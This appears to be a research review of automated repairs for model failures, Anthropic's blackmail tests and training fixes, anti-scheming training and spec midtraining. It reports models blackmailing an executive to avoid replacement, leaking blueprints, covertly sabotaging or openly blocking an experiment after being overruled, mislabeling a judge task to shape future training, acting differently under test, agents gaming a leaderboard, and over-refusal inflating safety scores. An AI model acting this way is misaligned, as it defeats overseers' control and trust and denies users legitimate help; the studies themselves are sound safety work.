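A3 wrote its own test queries, and its sycophancy repair did much better on them than on a benchmark from other researchers. In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues, working in the same Anthropic Fellows Program, had agents repair ten failures in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters by improving scores on public benchmarks. Their agents could choose the training method, while A3 always used supervised fine-tuning. The study's most useful experiments show how much a repair depends on which benchmarks the agents try to improve.

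### How the agents work

For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. They start from a survey of published methods that other agents compiled. Each agent proposes a method and writes it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posts the score to a shared leaderboard. The agents know which benchmarks count and how the untrained model scored on them, but they never see the test questions. A monitor model reads their code and rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from a larger model.

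Because of that last rule, the agents can't write the desired responses themselves. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 94% used templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the target model's own outputs. More than half used matched pairs, which are examples that differ only in the feature the model should respond to.

The best method for reducing deception uses such pairs. It aims to make a model stick to what it believes when a prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. Some training prompts contain a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and the desired response corrects it. Each is paired with a prompt in which the statement is true, and the desired response simply continues from it. Without the true versions, the model could learn to contradict whatever the prompt states. The method also includes harmless formatting instructions that the model should obey, since a model that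 learns to ignore pressure might otherwise ignore instructions too.

### A score that punishes one-sided repairs

The agents work on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the repair closes:

share of gap closed = (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The optimum is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. When a benchmark's score is one minus the failure rate, the fraction of the gap closed equals the share of failures removed.

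The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a repair closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another, the ordinary average is 45.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.90 × 0.01), or about 9.5%. A repair that closes 45% of both gaps scores 45%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero.

This discourages narrow repairs, but it also makes the weakest benchmark very influential. In the example, raising the 1% to 2% lifts the overall score to 13.4%, while raising the 90% to 100% lifts it only to 10%. If the weakest benchmark has 200 questions and the model originally failed half of them, the rise from 1% to 2% amounts to one question. Luck can therefore change the score a lot, and choosing the best of roughly 150 attempts favors the lucky ones.

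| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model repaired | Gap closed | Material in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Agents that use tools |
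| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Another privacy regulation |
| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | New games |
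| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Checks of summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Pushback over several turns |

These are Chen and colleagues' best results on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. The models and tests differ between rows, so the results do not show that reward hacking is easier to repair than sycophancy.

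### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues chose these benchmarks to test the same mechanism with new material. For instance, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so they tested the deception repair only on new forms of pressure.

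For two further tests, they picked whichever leading method did best on the held-out benchmark. They first used it to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, up to 14 billion parameters, and the gains persisted. They then audited the repaired models with Petri in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the models behaved better in almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The audits are the strongest of these tests because they played no part in choosing the methods.

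The size of the improvement varied, though. Petri's judge scores the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the average fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, although the same repair had closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. The Petri and benchmark scales aren't equivalent, but the repaired model was evidently still deceptive in many of the audits.

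Methods from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in the audits as the winners, scoring 2.5 on prompt injection and 5.4 on deception. Much of the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may therefore have made little difference elsewhere. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of these two failures. One deception method near the bottom of the leaderboard had a slightly positive benchmark score but made the model worse than no training (8.1).

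### What happened when agents tuned for a single benchmark

To check whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents repair prompt injection using Open-Prompt-Injection alone. They then tested the winning method on the other prompt injection benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Did the agents tune for it? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
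| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The negative figure means that the model became more vulnerable to extraction attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the repair was specific to the surface of one benchmark. But the InjecAgent result, which they chart but don't discuss, points to a different conclusion, because the repair carried over almost fully to agents that use tools.

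A likely explanation is that Open-Prompt-Injection and InjecAgent hide the attack in material the model is processing for someone else. Tensor Trust's attacks come from an online game in which players type messages to make a model reveal a secret or grant them access. The repair seems to have covered the first form of prompt injection but not the second.

This result also exposes a weakness in the main study, where InjecAgent is the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A repair that did nothing useful on Tensor Trust would have passed easily on InjecAgent, but would have looked like a complete failure if Tensor Trust had been held out instead. A single held-out benchmark can make a repair look better or worse than it is, depending on how closely it resembles the benchmarks used for tuning.

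The jailbreak version of the experiment was much larger. Three teams of eight agents repaired Phi-4-mini, with each team trying to improve the model's score on a different benchmark of harmful requests: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. They proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Of those, 405 passed checks on capability and over-refusal. On its own team's benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap for HarmBench, 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT.

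Almost none of this carried over to measures that the teams had not tuned for. Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three such measures, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. One measure rose and two fell.

In the average, a gain in safety could cancel out a loss in helpfulness, because one of the three measures is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. But two of the three measures fell, so at least one of the two unseen attack benchmarks must have got worse, which shows that the repairs did not produce a general resistance to jailbreaks.

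Chen and colleagues recommend tuning for as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones will produce a broad repair. They did not compare two benchmarks with five, so the number needed is unknown. Variety probably matters as well as number. All three deception benchmarks are parts of one dataset, MASK, and the deception repair did much worse in the audits than on its benchmarks. The prompt-injection benchmarks come from two unrelated sources, and that repair held up well in the audits. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the single-benchmark results.

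### Refusing more is an easy way to score well

The methods that failed the over-refusal check in the jailbreak experiment had some of the best safety scores.

| Benchmark the team tuned for | Gap closed by accepted methods | Gap closed by methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

The check required a model to answer at least 58% of a set of harmless prompts. The worst rejected model answered 6%. There is no such comparison for JailbreakBench, whose score appears to already account for harmless prompts.

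Both benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so selecting the highest-scoring model from many candidates can add to the over-refusal caused by training. A developer who trained 100 versions and kept the one with the highest safety score would probably keep one that refused most harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

If a high safety score is reported without an over-refusal test, the model could be well repaired or nearly useless. A capability check can't replace that test, because mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions rarely look harmful. A model can answer them normally and still refuse most questions about household chemicals, for example.

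The same thing happened with larger models. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, including deception, sycophancy and help with self-harm, as measured by Petri. The best version of GLM-4-32B that passed every check scored 21.6%. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten harms, but it failed the over-refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 rejected versions.

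The rejected version's over-refusal score was 1.87 on a scale from 1 (no fault) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request), compared with 1.01 for the original model. If every conversation scored either 1 or 10, even an average of 1.87 would mean a serious mistake in almost one conversation in ten. The score comes from adversarial conversations, in which refusing is often right, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary requests.

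Both winning versions only narrowly passed the over-refusal check. For GLM-4-32B, the lower end of the winner's margin of error was exactly at the limit, and for Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001 points. A search that rewards safety will tend to produce as much over-refusal as the check allows, so developers should set the limit at a level they would accept in the finished model.

Chen and colleagues also guarded against two less obvious ways of scoring well. A model could score well by producing harmless gibberish, so they checked for repetitive or very short replies. It might also behave well only when it detects an audit, so they rejected versions whose replies more often mentioned being tested.

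### Better data or a better training method?

In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could change. The table shows the percentage of the gap that each run's best method closed. One benchmark tests whether the model's feedback on a text depends on the user's opinion of that text. Another uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly.

| What the agents could use | Overall score | Feedback | Personal conflicts |
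|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| The same plus self-distillation, any data | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method, any data | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of the original assigns to each possible next word, much as in Han and colleagues' version of consistency training. These probabilities carry more information than a single written answer. The best unrestricted method also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, to push the copy away from sycophancy before the model learned from it.

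The experiment can't show whether the training method matters more than the data, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it does. Freedom to choose data wasn't enough under plain supervised fine-tuning, and adding self-distillation raised the score about fourfold. But no run combined a free choice of method with public data only, and the better methods may have worked partly because they could use data that the target model generated.

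The geometric mean also makes plain fine-tuning look worse than it was, because fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap on feedback but almost none on personal conflicts. In the third benchmark, users suggest wrong answers to factual questions. The overall scores imply that even the unrestricted method closed less than a tenth of the gap on this benchmark, although it is the closest to the study's own definition of sycophancy.

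Each row reports a single run on one small model, and Chen and colleagues did not test these repairs on the held-out benchmark or with Petri. They reasonably present the experiment as a case study.

Among methods for the same failure, those with larger training sets usually didn't score better either. Power seeking was the clearest exception. The typical size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. The agents chose these sizes themselves, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer added data to a fixed method.

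### Instruction following fell in every repair

The capability check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school mathematics problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format. Most repairs left MMLU and mathematics scores unchanged or higher, although the reward-hacking repair lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. All ten repairs lowered IFEval scores, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points each for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.

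All ten passed because the check rejected a method only if its score's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 prompts, a score has to drop by about 11 to 13 points to be rejected. Any one of the ten drops could be noise, but if the repairs had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because some repairs share a starting model and its baseline score, but a real loss is still a far more likely explanation than noise.

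Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but these results don't support that claim. Chen and colleagues more cautiously write that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. With 1,000 IFEval prompts instead of 200, the same rule would have detected drops of roughly 5 or 6 points.

The deception method suggests why instruction following suffered. According to its write-up, training a model to ignore pressure could also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions, so the method included examples to prevent this. The reported deception repair was still among the five with the largest losses.

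### Repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these experiments used a strong model to repair weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic normally adds. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together, using Petri as the test, and could create training data but not change the training method.

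In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Data alone achieved far more here than in the sycophancy experiment, although the model, starting point and test were different.

Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the dataset because the agent targeted this particular audit and kept the best of more than 50 attempts, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten failures. The early version had also already received some safety training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply to alignment overall, and they did not test whether the repair would last through extensive reinforcement learning on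 other tasks.

An earlier Anthropic experiment gives reason for caution. Agents found a way for a weak model to train a stronger one, and it worked almost perfectly on small open models. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the same method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was not statistically significant.

### Human researchers, cheating and the choice of test

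Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts. The scoring adds to the researchers' disadvantage, because an untested idea scores zero if it leaves one benchmark at its baseline.

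A second monitor looked for cheating after each run and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor relies partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might be harder to catch.

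*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research will contain undetected systematic errors, partly because optimization leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues respond that their task is safer because it uses benchmarks, not fallible people, to judge whether a repair works. Their own results suggest that benchmarks can miss errors too, since the agents' best repairs passed the capability check despite losing instruction-following skill that the check was too weak to measure.

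After its earlier experiment, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The hardest cases are failures so new or rare that no benchmark exists for them, so the agents have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, much as A3 does with Bloom.

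## When training on the failing scenarios is not enough: blackmail and sabotage by AI agents

When developers have a test for a failure, they can write training data that closely resembles the test. Anthropic tried this after its models blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. About 10,000 examples of good behavior in near-identical situations removed only a third of the failures, while a much smaller dataset about a different kind of situation removed nearly all of them.

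### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) introduced the tests. The term means that a model chooses harmful actions on its own to protect its goal or its continued operation. In the best-known test, a model manages email for an invented company and is told to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction, that an executive named Kyle will replace it with another AI system that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send email without approval, so it can threaten to expose him. In another test, it can leak a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor that shares its goals.

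Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. Anthropic had deliberately removed the alternatives, for example by making the chief executive unreachable, and had revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often. The rates therefore apply to models with few other options and can't be used as estimates for ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no real cases. The motive mattered, because no model blackmailed anyone when the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal.

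A prompt telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. That was still too high, so Anthropic turned to training.

### A gap in the safety training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, while the tests put the model in charge of an email account.

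This is another case of mismatched generalization, but here the unfamiliar element is tool use rather than an encoding. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model reads the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AI characters often do in science fiction. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also cites research showing that models tend to return to behavior they learned in pretraining.

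The evidence against the other two explanations is less complete. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the behavior. But they trained only on harmlessness tasks, so this result can't rule out a side effect of training for skills such as coding.

### Good behavior with and without reasons

For the first fix, the researchers used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests. In each, an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They sampled responses, kept those in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows the average failure rate on three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

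| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in look-alike scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike scenarios, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the third row, the researchers generated the responses with an added system prompt instruction telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model would learn to respond this way without being told. The model took the right action in both sets of responses, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. The failure rate dropped to about 3%.

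A likely reason is that examples of good behavior alone are consistent with too many rules. An agent that finishes its assigned work without mentioning the chance to sabotage a rival may have refused on principle, or it may not have noticed the chance. Including an explanation rules out some of these possibilities. Kim and Kim's small models refused fewer harmless requests when trained on reasons alone, and here reasons improved safety.

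The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instruction could also have changed the tone and quality of the responses. The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. The data did not include the model's hidden reasoning, so the reasons were explanations that a user could read.

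### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the model for advice. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resemble the tests.

The data rely on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Claude Sonnet 4 did the writing because Opus 4, though more capable, was more prone to the failure:

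1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. The model invents scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. It drafts the prompt, including the user's message.
4. It reviews the draft and improves it, for example by removing background that a real person would leave out.
5. It answers under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
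6. It rereads the conversation next to the relevant section and rewrites the answer to match that section more closely.

Skipping step 4 left a failure rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Skipping step 6 meant training on the first answers, which left the rate at 19%, barely below the 22% with no training, even though those answers came from a model already told to follow the constitution. Changing the subject from cornered agents to worried users was therefore not enough without better answers.

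The improvement also didn't require a stronger teacher, because Sonnet 4 wrote the data it was trained on. In the rewriting step, it was given the relevant text and a second attempt. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice data reduced failures to zero, but they also credit the final rewrite with a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies a failure rate of about 1%.

They don't report an over-refusal rate, and their published example gives a reason to measure one. A security architect for a power grid asks how much network capacity automated defenses should be able to affect before a person has to approve the action. The model discusses the risks at length but declines to recommend a number, and suggests that the architect bring several teams together to decide. That may be wise for a power grid, but a model trained on many such answers could start hedging on questions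 it should answer directly. Benign counterparts would include equally serious problems that call for a plain recommendation.

### Constitution documents, stories and unused tools

If the failure comes from what a model learned in pretraining, developers could try to change that directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on documents written by Claude. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, uses examples that resemble web pages more than conversations. The researchers then gave the model ordinary chat training.

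To get variety, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divided them into several thousand subtypes. It drafted documents for each subtype, revised them and scored them against the constitution. Some documents criticized the constitution, as real writing about it would. Models learned the constitution's contents better from these documents than from chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while chat data might teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

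The training data also included fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. The narration can explain a character's reasons as well as describe its actions, and many of the stories show characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. None specifically targeted blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

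The remaining 19% is not directly comparable with the 1% from the advice data, because the two experiments used different starting points and measures. In another test with a small model, the gains from documents and good chat data persisted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked as well as those about psychological health.

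The last change was to the reinforcement learning tasks, most of which were harmful requests in a simple chat. The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added a longer, more varied system prompt and descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task. The model's scores on the agent tests then improved faster during training, which fits the diagnosis that safety training had been too narrow. The researchers call the effect substantial in the introduction and small but significant in the results section, so its size is less clear. They also changed the tools and system prompts together, so the benefit can't be credited to the tools alone.

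### How training on a test can hide a failure

Low blackmail rates after training on look-alike scenarios can be misleading. Anthropic uses the blackmail test to gauge how its models behave in many untested situations. If training changes behavior only in situations that resemble the test, the wider problem remains, but the developer can no longer use the test to detect it.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on look-alike scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice scored best overall in them. Agents that tuned jailbreak repairs for one benchmark also improved little elsewhere.

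The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on look-alike scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the two models differ in many other ways.

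Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios resembling the test, so its score is weak evidence that the repair was broad. The later models' scores are more informative, but their training data may have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the scenarios.

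They make an exception for narrow faults, such as a specific jailbreak, where they consider it sensible to train directly on the failing inputs. It is hard to tell from a description which faults are narrow. "An email agent blackmails an executive who plans to replace it" is as precise as "a harmful request in the past tense", so a developer has to test whether related failures have the same cause.

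### OpenAI's anti-scheming training

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried a similar approach on scheming, a related failure in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measures scheming through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

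The training used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and to share its reasoning with people. Like Kutasov and colleagues, OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from principles would behave well in unfamiliar situations.

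The tests came from different researchers and methods than the training data, and they included failures, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance, that the training had not covered. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell by about 97% for both models, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The training had a smaller effect in a test based on realistic ChatGPT conversations. Deception, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of about 55%. OpenAI cautions that the two measures aren't directly comparable and doesn't fully understand the difference.

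One possible explanation is that the models behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being tested rose after the training, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. o3 took covert actions less often when the researchers inserted such reasoning into its chain of thought, and more often when they removed it.

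These figures roughly limit how much of the drop in covert actions stated test recognition could explain. If both rates come from the same tests, o3 said it recognized a test in an extra 2.2% of samples, while covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if each extra case prevented a covert action, more than 10 points of the drop would remain unexplained. For o4-mini, stated recognition could account for at most 4.6 of the 8.4 points. But a model might recognize a test without saying so, and these figures can't limit how much of the drop unstated recognition could explain.

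The blackmail tests have the same weakness. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to decide whether it was being tested, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Safety training could therefore lower the blackmail rate just by making the model more likely to suspect a test. Training on thousands of scenarios that resemble the tests seems especially likely to do this, though Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often their retrained models recognized the tests.

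Apollo Research also checked whether the effect of the anti-scheming training lasted through further training. After o4-mini was trained on other skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. In another experiment, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor before applying the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming found cases in which the model acted on it.

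The principles could easily cause over-refusal. One requires the model to assume that an uncertain case is a violation, and another requires it to refuse and alert someone if it can't follow the rules. An agent that applies these strictly might stop work whenever it leaves a minor detail out of a summary. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Apollo's summary reports how often the trained models stopped legitimate work.

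### Teaching the principles before the behavior

The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI used models that outsiders can't retrain. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining* and published their code. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave. Midtraining here means training the base model on documents about the spec, after pretraining and before training on conversations that show the desired behavior.

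A simple experiment shows the intended effect. Two copies of a small Llama model were first trained on documents about an assistant that preferred some cheeses to others. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences that fit either explanation, so the documents determined what each copy learned. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

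For agentic misalignment, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, then trained the models on documents about the spec and on simple conversations without tools. The table shows failure rates on the agent tests. The middle row is a version of deliberative alignment that uses only supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
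| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. The advantage over conversations with reasoning shrank as conversation data increased, and on Qwen3 both methods eventually approached zero failures. The spec also addressed the same motives the tests exploit, so the result is less surprising than an improvement from general stories about kind AI would be.

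Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more detailed ones. They started with a spec of five rules, then either explained the values behind each rule or added more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both versions reduced failures, but explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

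Three contributors to this work, including Kutasov, also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so it isn't an independent replication. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test of the general method. It uses an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The open model GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

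The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, despite training on 190 million tokens of charter documents. In ordinary chats, it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor way to check whether it will act on them.

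The documents also did little for rules that the later examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described these rules without showing anyone applying them. This matters because developers hope to use documents for situations they can't demonstrate.

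These results don't refute the repair of Claude. The charter's rules are arbitrary, and extending existing knowledge that blackmail is wrong may be easier for a model than applying an invented rule about crew rotation. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and expect that leading companies have better methods. They agree that the documents can shape what a model learns from later examples, but they found the effect fragile.

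Companies' own results on broad training are also mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the benefits tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved OpenAI models on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. Both results can be right, because the second method rewards behavior directly.

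### A new search for failures in later models

A model with a perfect score on the old blackmail test may still fail in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in models from several companies, including Claude models released after the repair. The researchers, from Anthropic and outside organizations including the UK's AI Security Institute, invented new scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts for serious failures.

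In one scenario, an agent objects to an experiment at an AI company, but its managers decide to proceed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Five Claude models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, never did so in 20 runs each. That is encouraging, but zero in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 15% for any one model. But the Claude models often interfered openly, blocking or changing the experiment without permission and telling the team. Opus 4.7 did this in two of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13.

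Another experiment found a failure that was much more common in Claude. A model had to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%. In its written reasoning, Claude sometimes acknowledged the refusal and then explained why the honest label would do harm.

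Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower rates for other companies' models do not show that those models are more reliable judges. Training a model to act on ethical reasons might encourage this kind of mislabeling, but the experiment can't test that because it didn't include a version of Claude without such training.

The result matters for repairs in general because developers often use a model to decide which responses are safe enough to train on. A more precise definition of compliance helped some judges more than others. With it, Opus 4.8 labeled 92.2% of cases correctly. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it returned no usable label in about three-quarters of cases, usually because it refused to give one.
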